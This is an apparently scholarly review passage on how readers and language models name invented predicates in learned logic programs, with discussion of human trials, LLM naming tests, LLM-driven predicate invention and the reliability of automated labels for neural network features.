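They used noughts and crosses, which most people already play well, and disguised it as the Island Game. Players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A system called MIPlain, related to Metagol, learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. For two moves it learned the following, where S and T stand for boards:

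```
win_2(S,T) :- move(S,T), win_2_1(T).
win_2_1(T) :- number_of_pairs(T,x,2), number_of_pairs(T,o,0).
```

A player has a pair when they hold two cells of a winning line and the third is empty. The invented predicate win_2_1 is therefore true when X has two ways to win next turn and O has none, a position that players of noughts and crosses would call a fork.

The rule for three moves has four more invented predicates, win_3_1 to win_3_4, which are less natural. For example, win_3_3 is true of a board if X has no pairs and win_3_4 is true of it. MIPlain's templates allow at most two conditions in a clause, so it had to split a long rule into pieces that don't correspond to anything a player would have a word for.

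Ai and colleagues unfolded these predicates, removed repeated conditions, and translated the result into English. Participants saw the English text next to pictures of the board, but never the predicates themselves. One explanation for a two-move win was that the move gives the player two pairs and the opponent none.

Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The analysis covers 58 whose initial scores were close to average. During training, they all saw the same kind of positions with the right answers, but only half also received explanations. Afterwards, everyone had to find the best move in new positions.

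- For wins in one move, the explanations made no difference.
- For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without (p = 0.028).
- For wins in three moves, the group with explanations did worse after reading them than before (p = 0.005).

Earlier trials with undisguised noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. The analysis of a student sample for the Island Game included only nine people, too few to support a conclusion.

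The researchers explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if it meets two conditions. Applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly, which rules out one-move wins, where one can simply look for the winning cell. And it must not be too complex to learn. They measure complexity by the number of programs a learner might have to search through. With *m* templates, *p* predicate symbols, at most *j* conditions in a clause and *n* clauses, that number is

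*mⁿ p*^((1+*j*)*n*).

For MIPlain, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2. Two clauses give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. The three-move rule has seven clauses after unfolding.

The estimates of people's limits come from written answers in which some participants described their strategies. The online participants seemed to manage about two clauses of the three-move rule, and the students about four. This account is partly circular, because the limits come from the same trial whose results they are used to explain. It is also odd to measure how hard a rule is to read by how hard it is to discover.

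Nobody in any group gave a good written description of a three-move win. Yet between 48% and 74% of the three-move choices that people had to explain were correct, even though the researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves. People can evidently play a good move without being able to state the rule behind it.

Ai and colleagues suggest that invented predicates might have made the three-move explanation easier by giving people an abstract description and letting them learn a concept in smaller parts. A reader who had already learned win_2_1, under whatever name, could have used it as one step in the longer strategy. But predicates like win_3_3 would probably have been extra things to remember, so the benefit would depend on which predicates the explanation kept.

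### Learning the parts first

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) later tested the idea of teaching in parts in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. They taught people with no programming background to sort fruit by weight, using a balance scale. Merge sort, an efficient method, repeatedly combines two sorted rows into one by moving the lighter of the two front fruits into the new row. A system related to Metagol learned both merging and sorting. The sorting program has three clauses if it can call the merging predicate and five if it can't.

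Some participants learned to merge before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first. Some also received explanations of merging based on the learned rules. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its order matched the correct one. People who learned merging first sorted better afterwards, and some rediscovered divide-and-conquer methods. Those who also received explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

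Merging here is like an invented predicate in a program, a component that larger rules can use. Participants became familiar with it by doing it. This suggests that practice might make a new component usable even for someone who has no word for it. But the trial didn't vary what participants called the component, so it can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of a name.

### Explanations written by language models

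In the trials on games and sorting, people had written the templates that turned rules into English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used language models instead. Participants had to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing where to add power and seeing whether a bulb lit. A good test splits the possible faults as evenly as possible. With ten possible faults, an even split yields 1 bit of information, while a split of one and nine yields only 0.47 bits. The researchers scored participants' choices on this basis.

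Hopper, an ILP system, learned the strategy in five steps, one predicate at a time. The first predicate, exclusively_powers, identifies the gates whose power can reach the bulb only through a particular point. The next, partition, uses it to split the gates into two groups. Ai and colleagues call all five predicates invented, and they are by the broad definition of 2017. But a person had entered each predicate's name and the number and types of its arguments into Hopper's input before the system learned the rule, so the predicates are closer to a series of targets than to p1.

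Two language models described the programs in plain English, and a third combined their descriptions and made up a name for each predicate it used. Participants therefore read about a "Path Checker", a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator". Three language models, two of which had also written some of the explanations, graded the results, and the researchers chose from the top quarter.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read the machine-written explanations and 42 read short ones by experts. The test problems were about circuits, water pipes and searching a list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these topics (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

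Among the 56 people who had done best on the first problem, those who read the expert explanations did better on circuits than those who read the machine-written ones or had no explanations. This was an exploratory analysis of a subgroup, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The language models that graded explanations had rated the machine-written kind above the hand-made templates that worked in earlier trials, so their ratings evidently didn't predict which explanations people would learn from.

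The researchers blame the length of the machine-written explanations. For the final step, choosing the best test, the machine-written explanation ran to over 300 words, while the experts needed three sentences. The experts' explanations also contained no invented names. They told people what to do, for example to mark each gate whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point. If the subgroup result holds up, people can benefit from a learned strategy without having a name for any of its predicates. But the two kinds of explanation differed in so many ways that the names may have made no difference.

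One difference is that the machine-written explanation of the second step is wrong. In the example circuit in the paper's appendix, gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, gate 3 feeds gates 4 and 5, and those two feed the bulb. A gate works only if all its inputs have power. If adding power just after gate 1 lights the bulb, then gate 1 must be the faulty one and the other four are fine. But a reader who followed the explanation would clear only gates that get all their power from the test point, and would still suspect gate 3 because it also gets power from gate 2.

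That explanation came from a version of the program that kept the human-supplied names, and "exclusively powers" may be partly to blame. The predicate is about whether a gate's power has to pass through the test point to reach the bulb, but in ordinary English the phrase suggests the reverse, that the test point is the gate's only source of power. The explanations for the other two steps came from programs with the names removed.

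## Tests of naming by language models

In the circuit experiment, language models made up names like "Path Checker" as part of longer explanations, and nobody scored the names separately. Gentili and colleagues tested naming on its own. They replaced some predicate names in logic programs with placeholders such as h0 or G, then asked language models to suggest a meaningful name for each.

### Naming finished rules

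Each of seven models suggests one name per placeholder three times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. Each model then picks the best of its own suggestions. Four of the seven models score all the picks, giving 1 for a correct and precise name, 0.5 for a correct but vague one, and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people later scored most of the same names on the same scale.

Gentili and colleagues wrote most of the rules by hand to resemble the output of an ILP system, so nearly every placeholder has a known original name. In the simplest program, P(A,B) holds if A and B are researchers and authors of the same paper. All seven models suggested some version of "coauthors". The name isn't quite right, because the rule doesn't require A and B to be different people, so every researcher with a paper counts as their own coauthor.

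A program about family relations had five placeholders, for parent, grandparent, common ancestor, sibling and cousin. ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-o3mini and Cohere's Command R+ named all five, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash named four. Among the three small open models, Llama 3.2 named two of the placeholders, and FalconMamba and Falcon3 named none.

In a program with 16 arithmetic predicates, the two ChatGPT models each named 15. Some were easy to name from their definitions. For example, the rule for "greater than" checks that X and Y are numbers and that X > Y. Greatest common divisor was harder, and only three of the seven models named it. In a later round, Falcon3 called it "swap and mod numbers", which apparently describes the steps of the calculation rather than its result.

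All these placeholders had defining clauses that the models could read. Four of the predicates also appeared in single-rule programs, where the placeholder was only in the rule's body, so the models had to name it from its role alone.

| Predicate | Models that named it with its definition in view (of 7) | Models that named it from its role alone (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 5 | 6 |
| Sibling | 5 | 4 |
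| Product | 6 | 2 |
| Quotient | 6 | 2 |

Removing the definitions hardly affected how well the models named the family relations. One more model named parent correctly without the definitions, but only because Falcon3 gave no usable answer for the longer family program. The models got much worse at naming product and quotient, and the rule these two come from helps explain why.

### The least-common-multiple rule

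The least common multiple of two numbers is their product divided by their greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, that is 24 ÷ 2 = 12. The program states this with two placeholders:

```
least_common_multiple(X,Y,Z) :- G(X,Y,V),
                                greatest_common_divisor(X,Y,W),
                                H(V,W,Z).
```

Only the two ChatGPT models found the original names of G and H, "product" and "quotient". But the rule is also correct under other readings. The reading in each row below gives the right answer for every pair of positive whole numbers, with 4 and 6 as an example.

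| V in G(X,Y,V) is | Z in H(V,W,Z) is | V when X = 4, Y = 6 and W = 2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X × Y | V ÷ W | 24 | 12 |
| 2 × X × Y | V ÷ 2W | 48 | 12 |
| the least common multiple of X and Y, plus their greatest common divisor | V − W | 14 | 12 |
| the least common multiple of X and Y | the least common multiple of V and W | 12 | 12 |

The last row works because W divides X and therefore V, which makes V the least common multiple of V and W. FalconMamba suggested "lowest common multiple" for G, and Llama suggested "least common multiple" for H. Gentili and colleagues marked both names wrong, but the rule is true when both are used.

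The last two rows arguably define the least common multiple in terms of itself, but the second row doesn't. Its only fault is a pointless factor of two. A reader rejects it because "product" and "quotient" are simpler and belong to a well-known formula, but neither reason is in the rule.

Even if the reader knows that G is "product", the rule only partly determines H, because it calls H only when W is the greatest common divisor of two numbers whose product is V. W² always divides V in these cases, so the rule never divides 6 by 3, and a predicate that gave a wrong answer for 6 and 3 would work just as well.

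So the models that answered correctly used their knowledge of arithmetic. This is a reasonable way to guess a name, and it is how people guess "parent" from the grandparent rule. But it depends on somebody having already written down the rule in terms of familiar parts. The predicate's role alone leaves several candidate names, as with the abduced relations between genres and languages.

### What the judges got wrong

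The model judges did not prefer the right names for G and H, even when given a list that included them. The human judges preferred the right names for both, though only narrowly for H.

| Placeholder | Suggested name | Mean score from four models | Mean score from 14 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | find least common multiple intermediate | 0.625 | 0.321 |
| G | compute product | 0.500 | 0.821 |
| H | compute lcm from gcd | 0.875 | 0.500 |
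| H | divide | 0.625 | 0.643 |

The two names the models rated highest both came from Gemini, which was also a judge and gave each of them full marks. The names are accurate in that V is an intermediate step towards the least common multiple. But they describe the predicate's role in one rule rather than what it does, so they would mislead a reader if another rule used H to calculate an average.

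The models also made odder errors when judging names. The correct name for the invented predicate in the cousins rule was "siblings". Gemini gave "siblings" 1 but gave its own suggestion, "sibling", 0. Command R+ gave both names 0 and its own suggestion, "different parents", 1. It also gave 0.5 to "rename h0" as a name for parent. Judging was still useful in some cases. All four judges gave full marks to "lcm" for the predicate that calculates the least common multiple in the arithmetic program. Two of them had failed to suggest it, so a name is evidently easier to recognise in a list than to produce.

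People made mistakes too. Four of the 14 gave "ancestor" full marks as a name for h0, which means parent, even though a reader who took h0 to mean ancestor would wrongly apply it to grandparents. Another four gave it half marks, which is defensible because every parent is an ancestor and the instructions allowed 0.5 for a name that is too general.

The hardest arithmetic predicate to name was "divisor", because of the order of its arguments. Several models suggested a version of "divisible", which reverses the relation (3 is a divisor of 12, but 12 is divisible by 3). The model judges gave 0.75 to three versions of "divisible" and 0.5 to "is divisor", while the human judges ranked "is divisor" first.

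Gentili and colleagues credit only Command R+ with the correct name for this predicate, but ChatGPT-o3mini had suggested "divides". "3 divides 12" and "3 is a divisor of 12" mean the same thing, so on a fairer count that model named all 16 arithmetic predicates correctly. Readers can still confuse the order of the arguments, though, so a two-place predicate needs a convention about which argument comes first as well as a name. Someone who reads parent(A,B) as "A's parent is B" when it means "A is a parent of B" has the right word but swaps parent and child.

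### A learned program and a chemistry dataset

Only one of the test programs came from an ILP system. Gentili and colleagues gave Popper some facts about two-way roads and one-way streets, and it learned which places one can reach from which:

```
inv1(A,B) :- road(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- one_way(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- inv1(A,B).
reachable(A,B) :- reachable(C,B), inv1(A,C).
```

Four of six models gave acceptable names for inv1, and the judges scored "direct connection", "directly connected" and "is connected" equally. "Is connected" is worse than the other two because, in ordinary English, it also describes two towns with another town between them. Reachable is true of such a pair, but inv1 is not.

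The most demanding test used rules from a standard dataset that records which chemical compounds cause mutations. Gentili and colleagues masked 24 predicates that describe rings and groups of atoms, and reported the names that the two ChatGPT models suggested. A selection follows.

| Original name | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-o3mini |
|---|---|---|
| anthracene | fused aromatic tricycles, non-overlapping | fused aromatic tricyclic system, no bridge |
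| phenanthrene | fused aromatic tricycles, adjacent | fused aromatic tricyclic system, with bridge |
| benzene | benzene ring | aromatic six-membered ring |
| carbon_5_aromatic_ring | cyclopentadiene ring | aromatic five-membered ring |
| ring6 | aromatic hexagonal bond pattern | six-membered ring structure |
| nitro | nitro group structure | nitro group structure |

Anthracene and phenanthrene both consist of three joined benzene rings, in a straight line in anthracene and at an angle in phenanthrene. The rule for anthracene captures the straight line by requiring that the two joins not be bonded to each other. ChatGPT-o3mini's "no bridge" and "with bridge" follow this distinction correctly, but a name like "fused aromatic tricyclic system, no bridge" only restates the rule in shorter form. Neither model produced the chemists' names, which a reader could use to look up what is known about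 the compounds.

When ChatGPT-4o did use chemical terms, some were right and some were wrong. A technical term carries more information than a restatement, so it can be wrong in more ways. "Benzene ring" is correct, and better than ChatGPT-o3mini's description, which also covers rings that contain nitrogen. "Cyclopentadiene ring" is wrong for an aromatic ring, because cyclopentadiene isn't aromatic. ChatGPT-4o also called ring6 "aromatic", although the clause accepts bonds of any type.

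Gentili and colleagues consider this test a failure. They attribute it partly to the masking, since a real learner would start with more named predicates than these models were given. Their judgment seems harsh for ChatGPT-o3mini, whose descriptions are mostly usable. No chemist scored the names, so we don't know how useful they would be to the people who need them.

With a looser prompt, Command R+ rewrote the masked predicate and added a new helper predicate, which a naming tool should never do. The final prompt told models not to change the rules, but Llama still rewrote most of the family program in one of its three attempts. A program that accepts names automatically should therefore take only the name from the model's output and insert it into the original clauses. As long as the name is new to the program, the proof about renaming guarantees that the program's answers stay the same.

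Names already in the program can also interfere with naming. Gentili and colleagues tried to help the three weakest models by asking about one arithmetic predicate at a time, with the earlier names filled in. FalconMamba rose from no usable answers to 11 correct names out of 16, while Falcon3 fell from 12 to 10 and Llama from 9 to 8. After naming an early predicate "even integer", FalconMamba reused that name for both divisor and greatest common divisor.

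These results are from 2025, and every model tested is now well out of date. When Gentili and colleagues ran the road test that summer, they could no longer use their two best models, so they used ChatGPT-5 instead. Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but it seems that nobody has repeated the test with them. The successes also count for somewhat less because, as Gentili and colleagues acknowledge, the rules are textbook material that the models may have seen in training. Neither problem affects the point about G and H, because a better model will guess "product" more often but the rule will be no more definite.

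### Naming while inventing

A language model can also propose the predicate itself, producing the name and the definition together. *LILO* (2023) describes an intermediate approach for programs that aren't written in logic, in which one component finds expressions that recur across programs and a language model then names and documents them. One recurring expression matched a, e, i, o or u, and the language model named it vowel_regex. The system could then express "consonant" as "not vowel_regex", which is correct as long as the text contains only letters.

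For ILP, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, had language models write new predicates and used Prolog to check them. Their system first runs a quick search to see whether the existing predicates are enough. If they aren't, the invention loop begins:

1. The language model sees five positive and two negative examples, along with a store of predicates from earlier tasks. It proposes one or more new predicates, each with a name and a definition in Prolog.
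2. Prolog tries to load each definition and reports any errors.
3. Prolog runs the definition on a sample of examples and shows the model what it returns for the positive ones and for the negative ones.
4. The model keeps or revises its proposal, for at most three rounds.

Aleph, an ILP system that can't invent predicates, then searches for a rule that uses the additions.

The tasks covered nine kinds of poker hand, from one pair to a royal flush. Language models are trained on text that includes the rules of poker, so Yu and colleagues disguised the hands as trains. Each card became a car, with its suit represented by the car's shape and its rank by the car's load. Each kind of hand became a direction of travel. When they asked the language model what the data described, it misidentified the data as Michalski's trains, a classic ILP puzzle.

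False names about trains hid the concept from the model, but it recognised poker immediately when suit and rank were given neutral labels such as X1 and X2.

In one run on the task for one pair, the model first proposed a predicate about cards of the same suit. Prolog's results showed that it was true of negative examples as well. (If it meant any two cards of the same suit, it was true of every hand, since five cards can't all have different suits.) In the next round, the model asked for the suit and rank of every card, and with the positive and negative hands side by side, the repeated rank was easy to see. In poker terms, the result was:

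```
has_duplicate_rank(H) :- exist_card(H,A), exist_card(H,B), A \= B,
                         rank(A,R), rank(B,R).
one_pair(H) :- has_duplicate_rank(H).
```

Here A \= B means that A and B are different cards.

Yu and colleagues ran each of seven language models five times on each of the nine tasks, for 315 trials per method. A trial succeeded only if the system found the correct rule.

| Method | Success |
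|---|---|
| Aleph alone, with each card in a fixed position | 6 of 9 tasks |
| Aleph alone, with cards in no fixed position | 0 of 9 tasks |
| Language model invents predicates, no check | 58% |
| Language model criticises its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog checks the predicates | 80% |
| Prolog checks, but no store of earlier predicates | 67% |

The language-model methods all used cards in no fixed position, so Yu and colleagues compare them with Aleph's score of zero, which makes the gain look larger than it is. Aleph failed at "one pair" because it could not express that two cards are different, which a person could have fixed by adding one predicate to the background knowledge. The language models could already write this as A \= B, and they could also write comparisons and sums.

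The check clearly helps. It raised one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, from 31% to 93%, though the strongest models gained little. Its advantage over self-criticism is less certain, because the 95% intervals overlap (68–78% and 76–84%). Self-criticism can also make results worse, as when one model dropped from 62% to 49% when it had to rely on its own judgement.

### Prolog checks the definition and not the name

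If the model had called its predicate has_same_suit and kept the same definition, Prolog would have returned the same results for every hand. The 80% therefore measures only how often the system found a correct rule, and Yu and colleagues didn't score the names.

The negative examples for each task were hands that rank lower in poker, so for one pair they were hands with no pair. The rule above correctly rejects all such hands, but it is also true of four aces, so it means "at least a pair" even though a person named the target one_pair.

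The model supplied the other name, has_consecutive_ranks, and defined it as having no repeated ranks and a highest rank exactly four above the lowest. The data counts an ace as 1, so the predicate is false for 10, jack, queen, king, ace, which any poker player would call consecutive. Aleph had to add a separate rule for that hand. The full program is correct, but a reader who relied on the name would wrongly expect the predicate to be true for this hand.

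We also can't be sure what the models' own names looked like. The models worked on trains with loads and shapes, and Yu and colleagues translated the rules back into poker terms for publication. They describe the results as interpretable, but they did not test this with readers. The name has_duplicate_rank is easier to read than inv1, but it comes from the translated version.

The names may have affected the success rates, since the model reads the names and definitions in the store of earlier predicates to decide what to reuse. The store helped most with hands that combine simpler ones. Success on the straight flush rose from 63% to 94%, because the model could combine the predicate for cards of one suit with the one for consecutive ranks. Success on the plain flush fell from 100% to 91%, perhaps because the extra predicates distracted the model. Yu and colleagues didn't test a store with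 the same definitions under labels like inv1, which would show how much of the gain came from the names.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites this work as a promising design and adds a limit that applies more to science than to poker. A formal check can show only that a new predicate is consistent with stated premises, so the cellist's "upper arm impedance" would have passed any check that Prolog could run. Experiments are needed to show that a predicate corresponds to a real regularity in nature.

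### How names vary with what the model sees

A model's choice of name also depends on how much of the program it sees and in what form. Gutierrez, Huchard and colleagues (2026) studied this for a related method, formal concept analysis, in *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis*. The method takes a table of objects and their attributes and groups the objects that share a set of attributes. Each group, called a concept, has an intent (the shared attributes) and an extent (the objects that have them all), which correspond roughly to the definition and the extension of an invented predicate. The software labels its concepts with codes.

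The example was a small dataset about pizzerias. One concept, CIng11, has the intent "vegetarian and vegan" and the extent shallot, mushroom, tomato and aubergine. The relational version of the method builds further concepts from it. CPizza31 contains the pizzas that have only ingredients from CIng11, and CPizzer36 contains the pizzerias that serve at least one pizza from CPizza31.

In March 2026, Gutierrez and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to name these concepts. They varied whether the model saw one concept or all of them, and whether codes such as CPizza31 appeared unchanged or were spelled out as attributes. They ran each version twice.

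CPizzer35 covers pizzerias that serve a pesto pizza made only with vegan summer ingredients. When the models saw it alone, they chose "Vegan Pesto Pizzeria" in all four runs. When they saw it with the other concepts, eight runs produced six different names, even ignoring a plural:

- Summer Vegan Pesto Pizzeria (twice)
- Pesto Pizza Pizzeria (twice)
- Pesto Vegan Summer Pizzeria
- Pesto Vegan Pizzeria
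- Pesto Summer Veg Pizzeria
- Pesto Summer Pizzeria

The concept was the same each time. "Pesto Pizza Pizzeria" leaves out "vegan", which is reasonable if the reader can see that the concept above it is called "Vegan Pizza Pizzeria". "Pesto Summer Pizzeria" could be a place that only opens in summer. A name may therefore suit a concept on its own but not in a diagram, or the reverse.

Some names were wrong in any context. When Claude was shown CPizzer36 alone, it called the concept "Vegan-Only Pizzeria" in one run and "Strict Vegan Pizzeria" in the other, but the concept includes a place with one vegan pizza and twenty with ham. Gutierrez and colleagues suspect that the model confused "at least one" with "only", both of which occur in the definition.

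ChatGPT tended to name concepts after their members. It called the concept of spring ingredients "Spring Scallop Ingredient", although burrata belongs to it too. Claude's "Spring Ingredient" follows the definition, and all five human judges preferred it. Claude also produced "All-Season Vegan Ingredient" for a concept with no members. Claude called the combination impossible in its explanation, but a reader who sees only the name would expect the concept to have members.

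Gutierrez and colleagues chose each model's best run for a full comparison of 28 concepts. The two models agreed on 16 names. Five people skilled in modelling and terminology accepted 11 of these unanimously and mostly rejected the other five, four of which described pizzerias by the pizzas they serve. The judges wanted longer names, such as "Pizzeria serving red pizza". So agreement between two models is some evidence for a name, but accepting every agreed name would have meant accepting five bad ones. Where the models disagreed, the judges usually preferred Claude's name.

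A bad name can also lead to other bad names. Gutierrez and colleagues imagine a model calling CIng11 "Legumes-only". If the model then uses that name to label the concepts built on CIng11, it may apply "Legumes-only serving" to a pizzeria whose vegan pizza is covered in mushrooms. Some earlier work on formal concept analysis added each new name to the data as an extra attribute, which makes such mistakes harder to trace. Keeping the original code beside the name would at least let a reader check the definition.

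They also found the failures useful, because a concept that neither model could name well often meant that the table lacked an attribute or had muddled categories. The same might hold for an invented predicate, although win_3_3 was hard to name only because a template had forced the learner to split a rule in two.

### How much the models rely on names

In nearly all these tests, the placeholder appeared alongside names that people had chosen, such as author, paper, road and vegan. Research on ordinary computer programs gives some idea of what happens without such names.

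In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs and asked models to summarise them. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code, but after the names were replaced it described changes to a grid and its neighbouring cells, line by line, without mentioning a game. On a set of such programs, its score for summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On solutions to programming contests, which already use mostly one-letter variable names, it fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports a similarly small effect, with random names reducing the share of known algorithms that models found by 4 to 5 percentage points.

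Models seem to recognise a standard algorithm from its structure but to need names to tell what a program is for. This fits the results for rules. Arithmetic and poker rules have distinctive structures, whereas the two clauses of parent only combine two other relations, just as inv1 combines roads and one-way streets. If mother and father were renamed b1 and b2, a model would have no more evidence of what parent means than a human reader would.

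Misleading names are worse than no names. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave programs names borrowed from unrelated code. The models' answers often followed the borrowed names, and neither special prompts nor further training removed the effect. Shen and colleagues tested old models, including GPT-3.5, so the effect may be weaker now, but the experiment with poker hands disguised as trains suggests that it persists in newer models. They also mention research in which misleading cues gave human programmers a false first impression.

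For an ILP system, this means a model's name for an invented predicate can only be as accurate as the names in the background knowledge. If someone had recorded guardians under "father", a model, like most people, would still call inv "parent".

### Does a language model replace the human?

These systems arguably show that an invented predicate can be understood without a person naming it. No one told the models that h0 was parent, and no expert had to sit beside the computer, as one did with CIGOL. In ADVENT the model wrote the definition too. The model did learn the word "parent" from people, but people also learn words from each other. The user who typed "adjacent" during the chess session hadn't invented that word, and nobody thinks the user was therefore just passing on other people's concepts.

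However, the model's vocabulary records the concepts that people have found worth naming. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) describes language models as rebuilding, from statistics about text, "concepts we recognize as natively human". On this view, asking a model for a name resembles Sato and colleagues' search through 1,345 named relations, but with a far larger list and no score for how well the name matches. People now contribute through the training data instead of choosing the name themselves. They also wrote the background names, the prompts and the answer keys, and converted the trains back into poker hands.

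The two sides mostly have different questions in mind, so their disagreement does not come down to a fact about the models.

 

When a new predicate expresses a familiar concept, a person doesn't have to look at it and think of a name, though someone should still check the language model's name against the clauses. These tests can't show whether a relation could be understood without any human concepts, because every name in them is made of human words.

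The difference matters most for a predicate that nobody has a word for. A model can then only build a description out of known words, as ChatGPT-o3mini did with anthracene. Such a description may be accurate and convenient, but it adds little to what the clauses already tell the reader. Testing whether it helps would require a trial with readers, using a new concept and neutral labels for the background predicates. Researchers who score automatic labels for parts of neural networks face a similar problem.

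## How learned rules compare with neural representations

A neural network also has unnamed parts that respond to some inputs and not to others. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer represents a token as a list of thousands of numbers. A neuron contributes a single number, its activation. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's numbers from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer, of which about 10 to 20 are active on a given token.

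In an autoencoder of this type, feature *i* is active on a token when

*w*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ > *θ*ᵢ,

where *h* is the layer's list of numbers for that token, *w*ᵢ is a list of weights of the same length, and *b*ᵢ and *θ*ᵢ are single numbers. This definition is as exact as the clauses for inv, but its vocabulary is different. The clauses use mother and father, while the formula uses entries of *h*, and nobody has a word for the 812th entry. The entries depend in turn on earlier layers. This chain does end in something familiar, the words of the text, but in a large model it gets there only after billions of multiplications.

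| | Invented predicate (inv) | Abduced relation (r2_abd) | Neural feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in a known vocabulary | Yes, clauses that end in named predicates | No | No, a formula over unnamed numbers |
| Extension | Follows from the clauses and the facts | A fixed list of pairs | Found by running the network on a text |
| Role | Visible in the rules that use it | Visible in the rule that uses it | Found by changing its value and watching the output |
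| How to test a name | Against the clauses or the extension | Against the list | Against the activations |

One advantage of a feature over an abduced relation is that anyone with a copy of the network can check whether the feature is active on a new sentence. The list for r2_abd covers only genres that were in the database.

### How far the readable definition goes

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers already have an exact program for a neural network's behaviour, the calculation it performs, and that nobody counts having it as understanding the network. The same complaint could apply to a long logic program. Without the invented predicate inv, the rule for an ancestor ten generations back has 1,024 clauses, all in plain words. A reader might spot the pattern, because the clauses list every combination of mother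 and father, but a learned program of that length might not have one. In the Island Game trial, people seemed to manage between two and four clauses.

Building invented predicates on top of one another keeps a program short, but the result is not always clear. The robot's ten doubling clauses are easy to follow, but the fragments win_3_1 to win_3_4 from the Island Game are not. Recursive definitions are also difficult because a reader can't eliminate them by unfolding.

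In all these examples, as long as the rules contain no negation, every true instance of an invented predicate still has a proof in named predicates. The recursive inv holds between Henry and Rose because Henry is Jane's parent, Jane is John's parent, and John is Rose's parent. Anyone can check those three facts without understanding inv in general. A proof may be long, and showing that an instance is *false* means ruling out every possible proof. A neural feature has no comparable proof, because its activation on a word comes from a sum of thousands of products, each involving a number without a name.

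An invented predicate doesn't always have a readable definition either. In IVNTR, a robotics system, a symbolic component invents the predicates and neural networks learn when each one is true. According to *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), IVNTR's developers say that the physical meaning of these predicates is hard to interpret. People who study neurons face the same problem.

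### How researchers label neural features

Researchers used to label neurons by hand, by reading the texts that activated each one most strongly. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated the job in 2023, using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a typical version of the procedure:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to run from 0 to 10.
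2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to a language model, and ask when the feature is active. The answer becomes the label.
3. Give a second model the label and ten more fragments, five with high activations and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

If *a*ₜ is the actual activation on token *t*, *p*ₜ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average, the score is

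*r* = Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)(*p*ₜ − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ₜ − *ā*)² · Σ(*p*ₜ − *p̄*)²].

A label's score is 1 if the activity it predicts rises and falls exactly with the feature's actual activity, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The score measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active, but not what the rest of the network does with the feature. In 2023 OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with labels that scored 0.8 or more, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

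Even the high-scoring labels were less accurate than their scores suggested. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on all the strings that fit the label and on no others. They checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with scores of at least 0.8. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the test strings that fitted its label (precision), and the label fitted 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (recall).

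They explain the gap with an imaginary neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The five high-activation fragments all contain "2000", so they can't reveal the mistake. A random fragment reveals the mistake only if it contains "2001". If one fragment in a thousand does, five random fragments will all lack "2001" about 99.5% of the time, and the wrong label can then get a perfect score.

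Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. They gave the network prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with its value from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried those concepts. No such experiment is needed for inv, because the grandparent clause shows where it is used.

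### Problems with the scores

Later work has questioned the scoring procedure as well as the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built autoencoders for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features from these networks got label scores similar to those from trained networks. So a high average score doesn't show that the features matter to anything the network has learned.

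The scores also depend heavily on which examples happen to be drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, where 0.75 or more counts as good. For the correlation score on the small model Pythia-160M, reliability was still 0.86 when they reworded the labels, but fell to −0.02, effectively zero, when they drew a different random set of examples. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another no more than chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly steady throughout, so reporting only averages hides the problem.

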